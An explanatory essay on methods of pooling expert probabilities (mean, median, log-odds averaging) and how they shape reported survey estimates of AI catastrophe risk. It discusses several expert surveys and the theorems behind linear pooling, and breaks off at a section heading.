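# Pooling Experts' Probabilities: What an Average Estimate of AI Risk Represents

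## What is opinion pooling?

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities for the same event into one probability for the group. It is useful when informed people disagree and somebody needs a single answer. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, mention a climate panel that must report to a government, a jury that must settle the facts of a case, and a hiker whose bolder and more cautious selves disagree about how safe a mountain is. Surveys of AI risk also pool opinions, usually without using the term, when they report the mean or median of researchers' probabilities that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe (informally, their "p(doom)").

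The oldest method is the weighted average, which Dietrich and List trace to a 1961 paper by Stone "or even Laplace". In 1964 Madansky added a requirement in RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups* that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian, a person who revises beliefs by the rules of probability. Engineers now use the same mathematics to merge the outputs of sensors and statistical models. According to *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), a survey written largely for those engineering uses, no pooling method is universally accepted or best in every setting.

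### Credences, odds and evidence

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in that claim.

A person's credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. This requirement is easiest to explain with a partition, which is a list of mutually exclusive outcomes, one of which must occur. For example, "AI causes a catastrophe this century" and "AI causes no catastrophe this century" form a two-member partition. Splitting the first into "extinction" and "a catastrophe with survivors" gives a partition with three members. Coherent credences across a partition are never negative and add up to 1, and the credence in any broader claim is the sum of the credences in the outcomes that would make it true.

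The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a standard illustration of what goes wrong when someone's credences in a claim and its negation add up to more than 1. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, who bets in line with those credences, will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the buyer spends $105, gets back $100, and loses $5 whether or not the claim is true.

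Much of the theory of pooling is easier to follow in odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 (one to four), and 90% to odds of 9. An event with odds o has probability o/(1 + o). Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50% and symmetrical around it, so 10% has log odds of −2.20 and 90% has +2.20. They have no minimum or maximum, and small changes in probability near 0% or 100% can be large changes in log odds. Going from 1% to 0.1% is a change of less than one percentage point, but in log odds it is as large as going from 50% to 91%.

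The stretching has a point, because log odds keep count of evidence. The probability that a person gives a claim before seeing some piece of evidence is the prior. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, then takes a very short form:

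new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Laplace reached this rule independently, according to the encyclopedia entry *Statistics, Foundations of*. Suppose the prior is 10%, or odds of 1/9, and a finding is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The new odds are 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, a probability of 25%. A second, unrelated finding of the same strength would bring the odds to 1 and the probability to 50%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each such finding adds 1.10 to the log odds, whatever their starting value. For this reason, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on forming beliefs under practical constraints, treats log odds as the natural unit for the strength of evidence.

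### Three ways to average

A pooling rule is a function that takes several people's probabilities and returns one probability, or one set of probabilities, for the group. In Dietrich and List's formal version, each member gives a credence for every event under discussion, and both the members' and the group's probabilities must be coherent. The definition has few other requirements, so even a rule that always copies one particular member's opinion qualifies. Theorists call such a rule a dictatorship.

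Suppose n people give the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and their weights are w₁, w₂, …, wₙ. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. If they are equal, each is 1/n.

The linear pool is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) give the example of three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. With equal weights, the pooled probability is 50%. If the third gets a weight of 1/5 because they work on other diseases, and the other two get 2/5 each, the pooled probability is 46%.

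The logarithmic pool, for a yes/no question, averages the log odds instead:

log odds of the pooled probability = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))

With equal weights, this amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the nth root of the product of the n odds. The epidemiologists' odds are 0.25, 1.5 and 2.33. Their product is 0.875, its cube root is 0.956, and the pooled probability is 0.956/1.956, or 48.9%.

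The median is the middle answer. Put the probabilities in order from p₍₁₎, the lowest, to p₍ₙ₎, the highest; then, if n is odd,

pooled probability = p₍ₖ₎, where k = (n + 1)/2

If n is even, the usual convention is to take the midpoint of the two middle answers. For the epidemiologists the median is 60%. The medians for "yes" and "no" always add up to 1, but the medians for three or more outcomes may not. Suppose three people each give 80% to a different outcome and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every outcome is 10%, so the three medians add up to only 30% and are incoherent as a set of probabilities, even though each person's answers were coherent.

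The linear and logarithmic pools barely differ on the epidemiologists, whose credences all sit well inside the scale. They come apart when some answers lie close to 0 or 1, as some do on the following invented panel. Five forecasters give their probabilities that AI causes a catastrophe:

| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | −6.907 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.595 |
| 5% | 0.0526 | −2.944 |
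| 20% | 0.2500 | −1.386 |
| 90% | 9.0000 | +2.197 |

The mean of the five probabilities is (0.001 + 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.9)/5 = 1.161/5 = 0.232, or 23.2%.

The median is the third of the five answers, 5%.

The last column sums to −13.635, and dividing by five gives −2.727. The geometric mean of the odds is therefore e^(−2.727) = 0.0654. These pooled odds correspond to a probability of 0.0654/1.0654 = 0.061, or 6.1%.

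We can also get 6.1% from a longer calculation using geometric means, which is why the logarithmic pool is also called the "geometric pool". The geometric mean of the five probabilities of catastrophe is 3.9%, and the geometric mean of the five probabilities of no catastrophe is 59.6%. These add up to only 63.5%, so we rescale them to add up to 100%, which makes the probability of catastrophe 3.9/63.5, or 6.1%. With more than two outcomes, we still take the geometric mean for each outcome and then rescale.

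The same five answers yield a mean of 23.2%, a median of 5% and a logarithmic pool of 6.1%. Most of the gap comes from the forecaster at 90%, who contributes 18 of the mean's 23.2 percentage points, while the two lowest forecasters together contribute about a fifth of one point. If the most optimistic forecaster goes from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, the mean is still 23.2%, to one decimal place, and the median is still 5%, but the logarithmic pool drops from 6.1% to 2.5%. If instead the most pessimistic forecaster goes from 90% to 99%, the mean rises to 25.0% and the logarithmic pool to 9.6%, and the median is still 5%.

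This sensitivity becomes a defect if the optimist answers exactly zero. The logarithmic pool is then zero, however high the other four estimates are, unless one of them is 100%, in which case the rule gives no result. Dietrich and List therefore define the rule only for people who give every possibility a positive probability.

### What the pooled number is for

Choosing which of the three figures to report takes more than arithmetic. Dietrich and List hold that the choice depends on the context and on the status the collective opinion should have, and they pose three questions for anyone about to pool opinions.

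Pooling can aim for a compromise or a consensus. In a compromise, members use the collective probability when they speak or act for the group but privately keep their own. In a consensus, they all adopt the collective probability as their own. Elkin and Pettigrew observe that theorists often treat pooled credences as compromises. A consensus on the panel's mean of 23.2% would require some members to change their beliefs greatly. The forecaster at 0.1% would have to raise their odds about 300-fold. By Bayes' rule, hearing the other four opinions would have to count as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 300. The forecaster at 90% would have to cut their odds by a factor of 30.

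Another question is whether the justification should be epistemic or procedural. On the epistemic view, a good pooled probability reflects the evidence or tracks the truth, so more competent forecasters should have more influence. On the procedural view, it should represent the members fairly, which may mean giving them equal weights even if their skill differs. These aims conflict once there is reason to think that, say, the forecaster at 5% has the best record of the five. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be defended on procedural grounds but not on epistemic ones.

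How to pool opinions depends partly on what information they rest on. At one extreme, all the members have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. At the other, each has private information and shares only some common background with the rest. If five people with the same information all arrive at 90%, the group has no obvious reason to give a different figure. If each of them instead reached 90% from a much lower prior because of separate evidence, the combined evidence supports a figure above 90%, which no average of the five can produce. Forecasters of AI risk have read many of the same papers but also know things their colleagues do not, so a real panel will fall somewhere between these extremes.

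A more basic question is who will use the number. In *Combining Probability Distributions*, a review of the early literature, Genest and Zidek (1986) distinguished between experts forming a consensus, someone else using the experts' opinions, and a group making a decision. Three uses matter most for a survey figure.

The first is to summarise views for a third party, such as a policymaker who wants to know what the experts think. A number used this way should describe the experts' answers well. The panel's mean is a poor guide to the typical answer, since four of the five forecasters gave a lower figure. The median is better, but somebody who hears only "5%" would not know that one member of the panel expects a catastrophe.

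A group can also use a pooled number to make a decision. If the epidemiologists have to agree on how much money a government should set aside for polio patients, they need a probability to plan with, and they don't all accept any one of their three. Elkin and Pettigrew add that the group may be held responsible for the result. If a company's product injures people, a court may want to know how likely the board, as a body, thought the injury was. Used this way, the number serves as the group's own credence, so incoherence could cost the group money just as it costs the buyer of the two tickets.

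The last use of pooling is to inform a reader's own belief. *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* describes a decision maker who knows little about a question, consults several experts and must combine their answers into one distribution before starting any analysis. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a meteorologist who must tell the governor of Florida how likely a hurricane is to hit Miami. Three equally trusted weather models put the chance at 10%, 25% and 70%. The governor wants one best guess, all things considered, whether or not it is fair to the models.

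A reader who treats the AI panel in this way can also use anything else they know about the forecasters. For example, if the forecasters who said 20% and 90% both relied on the same argument, which the five percentages alone would not show, the reader has a reason to treat their estimates as weaker evidence than two independent ones.

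## What do surveys of AI risk report?

Surveys quoted as estimates of AI risk have headline figures ranging from 0.38% to 34%. Part of that range comes from the choice of average, as it did with the invented panel. The surveys also differ in the outcome they ask about and in who answers.

### Four surveys

The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. In the panel's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people) within five years.

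In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports experts' probabilities of a catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave a catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The medians were 1% and 5% for 2050, and 0.08% and 1% for 2030.

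A smaller survey from February 2026 has much higher figures. Its 59 respondents attended the Summit on Existential Security, which the Centre for Effective Altruism holds for leaders in the field of existential risk (roughly, threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). They answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34.1%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

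The best-known survey is older and far larger. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each respondent received, at random, one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version asked about AI advances causing this outcome at any time. The median of its 1,321 answers was 5%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a mean of 16.2%. Another version asked the same question about the next 100 years. Its median was also 5%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4%. The third asked only about humans being unable to control advanced AI. Its median was 10%, which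 is oddly high because the other versions covered AI advances of every kind.

Nearly all the respondents also answered a broader question about how likely the long-run effects on humanity would be to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" if machines one day did every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 9%.

AI Impacts ran another wave of its survey in 2024. The survey's leader, Katja Grace, described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025 (Grace, 2025, *FAQ*), but the 2023 wave still appears to be the latest with published results.

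The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments). They gave their probabilities in a four-stage process that included debates. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median superforecaster put AI-caused extinction by the end of the century at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI-caused catastrophe, with a threshold of 10% of people dying within five years, the medians were 2.1% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts.

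The tournament had fewer than 30 AI experts, so their median is uncertain. Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median of 3%, and of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. They also give medians of 2% for the tournament's specialists in nuclear and biological risks and 4.75% for its generalists in existential risk.

### What the choice of average does

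The 1,321 answers in the AI Impacts survey are skewed, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The lower half of the answers are all 5% or less, so they add at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean. The upper half must add at least 13.7 points, so those answers average at least 27%. "The average researcher says 16%" describes this group poorly, since 53% of respondents gave less than 10%.

The Summit answers are skewed too, but the mean is only about 1.4 times the median, compared with more than three times in the AI Impacts survey. Nobody at the Summit answered below 5%, and nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more.

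Whether opinion seems to have changed can depend on which average a reader uses. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years. Many people answer in round numbers, so a large block of respondents sits at exactly 5%, and the distribution can shift a good deal before the median changes. This makes the median a poor measure of change, but it also keeps it stable when a few respondents are missing or eccentric. In her FAQ, Grace calculates that the medians for the extinction questions would still be 5% even if the least concerned 5% of people had dropped out and another 5% had skipped the question.

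None of these headline figures is an average of log odds. The XPT gives the best idea of what difference such an average would make, because its organisers published the individual answers, which cover an enormous range. The highest probability any superforecaster gave for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of zero. Among the experts and superforecasters together, again excluding zeros, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

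Suppose we pool two people, one at each of those percentiles. The mean of their probabilities is 18.5%. Their log odds are −13.87 and −0.53, which average −7.20, or a probability of 0.07%. The mean probability is about 250 times as large as the one from averaging log odds. If the lower probability were a thousand times smaller, the mean would still be 18.5%, but averaging log odds would give odds about 32 times lower.

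Seven people in the tournament gave AI-caused extinction a probability of exactly zero, so the logarithmic pool of the whole group is zero too. To get a usable answer, an analyst has to replace the zeros with small positive probabilities. In a pool of 169 people, replacing seven zeros with one in a quadrillion instead of one in a million would cut the pooled odds by more than half, but would not noticeably change the mean or the median.

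People probably can't tell such small probabilities apart. Checking whether someone's one-in-a-million forecasts are accurate would take millions of them, so even a superforecaster's record is little evidence of accuracy in that range. Answers may depend more on the format of the question than on what people believe. In a side experiment with members of the public, the XPT's organisers asked one group for the risk of human extinction from all causes as a percentage, and the median was 5%. Another group first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and gave the risk in the form "1 in X". Their median was one in 30 million.

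Grace doubts that this effect undermines the AI Impacts results, partly because someone who means a tiny number would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%. She suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but correctly adds that this doesn't affect the median and barely affects the mean. It would be decisive for an average of log odds, because somebody who writes 1% and means one in a million misreports their log odds by 9.2, which is more than the difference between the log odds of 1% and 98%.

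Averaging log odds would be less of a problem for the Summit survey, because all the answers were between 5% and 95%. The log odds run only from −2.94 to +2.94, so if one of the 59 respondents switched from the lowest answer to the highest, the average log odds would rise by just 0.1.

### What the questions are about

The outcomes behind these figures differ in severity, cause and deadline, and some of the probabilities hold only under a condition:

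| Survey | Outcome | Cause | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP Wave 9, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | AI | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress |
| Summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | 2100 | None |
| AI Impacts, 2023, extinction questions | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | AI | None, or 100 years | None |
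| AI Impacts, 2023, long-run question | "Extremely bad" effects, such as extinction | Machines that outdo humans at every task | None | Such machines exist |
| XPT, 2022 | Extinction, or more than 10% of people dying within five years | AI | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | None |

In the XPT, the same people estimated the probability of extinction and of the death of a tenth of humanity, so their answers show how much the choice of outcome alone can affect an estimate. The AI experts' median was four times as high for the second outcome as for extinction, and the superforecasters' median was more than five times as high.

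Disempowerment is harder to classify because it could mean that AI systems or their owners make all the important decisions while most people live on in comfort, or it could follow a war that kills billions. One Summit respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another did not count a future in which humans hand over power to a successor species that keeps many of their values. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the AI Impacts figures is literal extinction, and sees some evidence that the share is low. Calling the 5% a "risk of extinction", as news reports often do, is therefore misleading.

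To see why figures for different outcomes can't be averaged together, consider one person with coherent credences over a partition of this century's possible outcomes. The numbers are invented:

| What AI does | Credence | Counts as extinction | Counts as extinction or disempowerment | Counts as over 10% dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives humanity extinct within a few years | 2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
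| Disempowers humanity for good, with over 10% dead | 1% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disempowers humanity for good, with fewer deaths | 6% | No | Yes | No |
| Kills over 10% of people, but humanity recovers | 4% | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 87% | No | No | No |
| **Answer to the survey question** | | **2%** | **9%** | **7%** |

The same person would answer 2% to an extinction question, 9% to one worded like the AI Impacts survey and 7% to one worded like LEAP's. The average is 6%, which is not this person's probability for any of the three events. The answers differ because the questions do, so averaging them resolves no disagreement. If three people had given these answers in separate surveys, a reader could not tell whether their views differed. Pooling makes sense only for probabilities of the same event. For different events, we can only check whether the answers are consistent. For example,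 nobody should give extinction from AI within a few years a higher probability than the death of a tenth of humanity from AI.

Some of these estimates also include risks from causes other than AI. The Summit's organisers did not mention AI in their question, so the 25% includes nuclear war, engineered pandemics and everything else, although one respondent explained their answer in terms of superintelligence. In LEAP's rapid world, the median expert gave a 15% probability to a catastrophe from any cause, compared with 10% for one related to AI. The institute also calculated the share of total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about 67% in the rapid world and 30% in the slow one.

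LEAP's main figures are conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities that hold on the assumption that something else is true. To turn them into an overall probability of catastrophe, an expert would need to weight each scenario by how likely it is:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow) + P(in between) × P(catastrophe if in between) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid)

If every expert thinks that faster progress means higher risk, each expert's overall probability lies between their answers for slow and rapid progress. The panel's overall median must then lie between the slow median of 2% and the rapid median of 10%. The published medians don't narrow this range further, partly because the median expert for slow progress may not be the median expert for rapid progress.

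Panellists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute forecast, on average, that 23% of the panel would eventually vote for the rapid-progress scenario. In a summary of earlier results, the institute's *Introducing LEAP* stated instead that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, a description the institute later corrected. Somebody who is sure that progress will be moderate can still expect 23% of their colleagues to vote for "rapid". Using 23% as the missing weight and multiplying it by 10% would therefore not give the part of the risk that comes from the rapid world.

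Even the word "catastrophe" means very different things in different surveys. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which panellists can revise their answers between rounds after seeing a summary of the group's. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a news report on the June 2026 study, lists what counted as a catastrophe: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause one by 2030. LEAP's median probability for 2030 is 1% even if AI progress is rapid, but its death threshold is about 800 times higher. When LEAP's organisers asked about an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert gave it a 62%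 chance.

### Who answered

The effect of who is surveyed is clearest when different groups answer the same question at the same time. In the XPT, the AI experts' median probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and the debates did not close the gap.

In other comparisons, the surveys differ in more than their samples. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an audience at Harvard University that answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk, which probably explains much of the difference. But the organisers had also changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a free answer, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys.

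Organisers sometimes choose participants for their opinions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger discussed their differences. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The average of the two figures is about 10%, but that number mostly reflects the choice to weight the groups equally.

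The difference in samples also makes it hard to tell whether experts have become more or less worried since 2022. The XPT's AI experts gave a median unconditional probability of 12% to an AI catastrophe by 2100. Four years later, LEAP's median for a catastrophe with the same death toll and deadline was 10%, even assuming rapid progress. But the XPT figure comes from a few dozen AI specialists, while the LEAP panel also includes economists and policy experts, so the lower figure may not mean that concern has fallen. To find out whether any of them changed their minds, a survey would have to ask the same people the same question in both years.

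## When is it right to average the probabilities?

The means that AI surveys report are linear pools with equal weights, applied to a single event. A linear pool can also cover a set of events, using the same weights for every event. If the members' probabilities are coherent, so are the pool's. For example, when A and B cannot both happen, each member's probability for "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities for A and for B. The weighted average of those sums equals the sum of the weighted averages, so the pool's probabilities add in the same way.

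### One reliable expert

The most direct argument for averaging starts from uncertainty about which expert to believe. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who consults several experts, exactly one of whom gives well-calibrated probabilities that account for all the available information. The other experts' answers add nothing useful. The person doesn't know which expert is the well-calibrated one, and seeing the answers doesn't help identify them.

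The reader can then work through the cases. If expert i is the reliable one, the reader's credence should be pᵢ. Weighting each case by its probability gives

P(catastrophe) = P(expert 1 is right) × p₁ + … + P(expert n is right) × pₙ,

which is a linear pool whose weights are the reader's own probabilities that each expert is the right one. For the invented panel of five forecasters, with a one-in-five chance for each, the answer is the mean of 23.2%. The model also explains why the most optimistic forecaster hardly affects the mean by switching from 0.1% to 0.001%. If that forecaster is right, the danger is negligible either way, and nearly all the reader's worry comes from the chance that somebody else is right.

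The assumptions are strict. The weights add up to 1 only if the reader is sure that somebody on the panel is right. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance of that, and would otherwise believe 2%, should arrive at 12.6%. The reader must also be unable to tell from the answers who is reliable. A commenter on the essay gives an example where the answers are strong evidence of this. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket worth buying. Another commenter gives an example with the same numbers in which the outlier is the one to trust. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine of them reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth says one in ten, having looked up the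 sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

So a reader can't tell from the probabilities alone whether to average them. A reader of the AI panel has to decide whether the forecaster at 90% is more like the lottery player or the person who checked the database. If the reader cuts that forecaster's weight from 20% to 5% because of the 90% answer, and divides the other 95% equally among the other forecasters, the pooled probability falls from 23.2% to 10.7%.

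### Pooling one event at a time

Another defence of the linear pool derives it from two general requirements for a pooling rule. Eventwise independence requires that the group's probability for an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Unanimity preservation requires that if all members have the same probabilities for everything, the group adopts them. Aczél and Wagner in 1980, and McConway in 1981, proved that if there are more than two possible worlds (complete ways things could turn out), the linear pools are the only rules that meet both requirements for every combination of coherent opinions.

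This is surprising because eventwise independence seems to allow a different formula for every event. Dietrich and List (2014) outline a two-stage proof in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*. We can follow it with three mutually exclusive outcomes, A, B and C.

The first stage is to show that every event needs the same formula. The two requirements together imply that if everyone gives B a probability of zero, so does the group. In that case "A or B" is as likely as A, both for each member and for the group, so the two events must have the same formula. By the same reasoning, if everyone gives A a probability of zero, "A or B" must have the same formula as B. One function, D, therefore applies to every event.

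Now suppose the members give A the probabilities x₁, …, xₙ and B the probabilities y₁, …, yₙ. For the group to be coherent, its probability for "A or B" must be the sum of its probabilities for A and B:

D(x₁ + y₁, …, xₙ + yₙ) = D(x₁, …, xₙ) + D(y₁, …, yₙ)

This is a version of Cauchy's functional equation. Its only solutions that stay between 0 and 1 have the form w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with no negative weights. The weights add up to 1 because the group must be certain of anything that all its members are certain of.

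Averaging log odds separately for each event can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the log odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Averaging the probabilities gives each event one third, for a total of 100%.

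The proof needs at least three outcomes, so it does not apply when there are only two, such as "AI causes a catastrophe" and "it does not". Coherence then requires only that the group's two probabilities add up to 1. The median and the logarithmic pool meet this condition, depend only on the members' probabilities for the event, and preserve unanimity. The theorem therefore does not support using the mean for a p(doom) taken from one isolated question, and it gives no reason to prefer the panel's mean of 23.2% to its median of 5% or its logarithmic pool of 6.1%.

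Asking about several deadlines doesn't change this. A catastrophe by 2030 is also a catastrophe by 2050 and by 2100, and Dietrich and List prove that non-linear rules are still possible when events are nested in this way. Taking the median is one example, since the median for an earlier deadline can never exceed the median for a later one.

### Splitting a question

McConway also showed that eventwise independence is equivalent to marginalisation, the requirement that removing some events from consideration make no difference to the pooled probabilities of the rest. To see what can happen without it, take two invented forecasters who agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, but not about which kind to expect:

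| | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Second forecaster | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Linear pool | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% |

If the survey asks only about "catastrophe", both pools give 10%. If it splits catastrophe into two kinds, the linear pool still gives 10% in total, but the logarithmic pool drops to 6.25%. With the logarithmic pool, an organiser who wanted a lower figure could get one by adding detail to the question, without either forecaster changing their mind. Dietrich and List count protection from this kind of agenda manipulation as a practical advantage of eventwise independence. It is also convenient, since a committee can deal with one event at a time.

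They also give a democratic argument, that a group's view on an issue should depend only on its members' views on that issue. The argument is much weaker for artificial compound events. It is hard to see why the group's probability for "snow or wind" should depend only on members' views of that combination, and not on their views of snow and wind separately.

The drawback is clearest when members know about different things. Suppose an AI researcher gives 10% to a catastrophe from AI, 1% to one from an engineered virus and 89% to neither. A virologist gives 2%, 5% and 93%. A sensible group might trust each of them on their own subject, and so give 10% to AI, 5% to the virus and 15% to "AI or virus". Eventwise independence rules this out, because the two experts give "AI or virus" 11% and 7%, and no weighted average of those is 15%. A linear pool can't give the researcher more weight on AI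 and the virologist more weight on viruses, because weights that vary from event to event can make the group's probabilities incoherent.

The classic theorem requires opinions about all such compounds. Three logically unrelated yes/no questions generate at least 256 events, and four generate at least 65,536. Real panels answer only a few of them, so Dietrich and List studied what happens when the compounds are left out. With three or more unrelated questions, linear pools are again the only option, but only under a stronger unanimity requirement. If every member's answers are consistent with being certain of some claim, even a compound one that nobody asked about, the group's answers must be consistent with certainty of it too. In a companion paper, Dietrich and List (2013) require independence only for basic events and let the pooled results constrain the rest. Pooling on the basic events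 is still linear under various assumptions, so the compound-event objection weakens the case for linear pooling but doesn't defeat it.

### Decisions that every member supports

Groups often pool probabilities to decide what to do. It would be awkward if every member expected one option to do more good than another but the pooled probabilities reversed the ranking. Economists call the requirement that this never happen the ex ante Pareto condition. Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate it with three effective altruists who value outcomes identically but disagree about the facts, and who want to publish a joint list of the best charities.

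Suppose the two forecasters in the table also assign the same utility to every outcome, and are considering a safety programme that lowers utility by 8 units but saves 100 units if either disaster would otherwise happen. Each forecaster expects a net gain of 0.10 × 100 − 8 = 2 units, and the linear pool gives the same result. With the logarithmic pool, the expected gain is 0.0625 × 100 − 8 = −1.75 units, so the group rejects a programme that both its members want.

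When members share a utility function, a linear pool can never give a higher expected utility to an option that every member rates lower. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Under a linear pool, it is therefore the weighted average of the members' expected utilities, so if every member expects more from one option, the average is higher too.

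Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved a converse, that only weighted averages satisfy the Pareto condition when events can be divided into ever less probable ones. The reason is easiest to see with three outcomes, where each person's probabilities are a point in a triangle and the possible weighted averages fill the space between the members' points. If the group's point lies outside that space, a straight line can separate it from all the members' points, and that line corresponds to some choice on which every member disagrees with the group. Mongin considered one set of opinions at a time, so the weights can change when the opinions do. Showing that the weights must stay fixed requires a further argument, such as the one from eventwise independence.

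For an isolated yes/no question, the Pareto condition is again too weak to single out the mean. Each choice between two options then depends on whether the probability is above or below some threshold. If all five members of the AI panel give probabilities on the same side of that threshold, every figure between their lowest and highest answers is also on that side, including the median and the logarithmic pool.

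### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The guarantee does not hold if members want different things. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of Jasper and Kamal, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Ocean* but don't know whether it is a nature documentary or a heist film. Jasper is 75% sure that it is a documentary, and he values a documentary at 3 and a heist film at −5. Kamal is 75% sure that it is a heist film and has the opposite tastes. Each expects a utility of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going and 0 from staying at home, so both want to go. Their equally weighted linear pool gives each kind of film a probability of 50%, which makes the expected utility of going −1 for both of them.

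The pool may not be at fault here, since Jasper and Kamal want to go only because each expects a film that the other would hate. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls such agreement spurious. In his main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect it to end their traditional way of life, and would be glad. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge only to make it slightly more convenient. Mongin argues that because their reasons conflict, their shared preference gives an outside body no reason to build the bridge.

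If unanimous preferences don't always deserve respect, the fact that linear pooling respects them is a weaker argument for it. This is true even when people share the same utilities, because Mongin counts their probabilities among their reasons. The two forecasters both support the safety programme, but one mainly fears extinction and the other disempowerment. Their agreement still looks sound, because the programme works against both dangers and they agree on the total risk. Mongin accepts that whether agreement counts as spurious depends on how finely the reasons for it are described.

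Agreement about probabilities can mislead too. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 10% are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Someone who has drawn a white ball will say 10%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 10%, the linear pool is 10%, but an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both balls were white and the total is certainly even.

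Mongin concludes that the example casts doubt on linear pooling. The example casts equal doubt on the median and the logarithmic pool, which also give 10%. The problem comes from private information and disappears if the two people hear each other's answers, because both will then change to 100%. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) uses the term "complementary ignorance" for agreement that exists only because people know different things.

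### A fair compromise or a justified belief?

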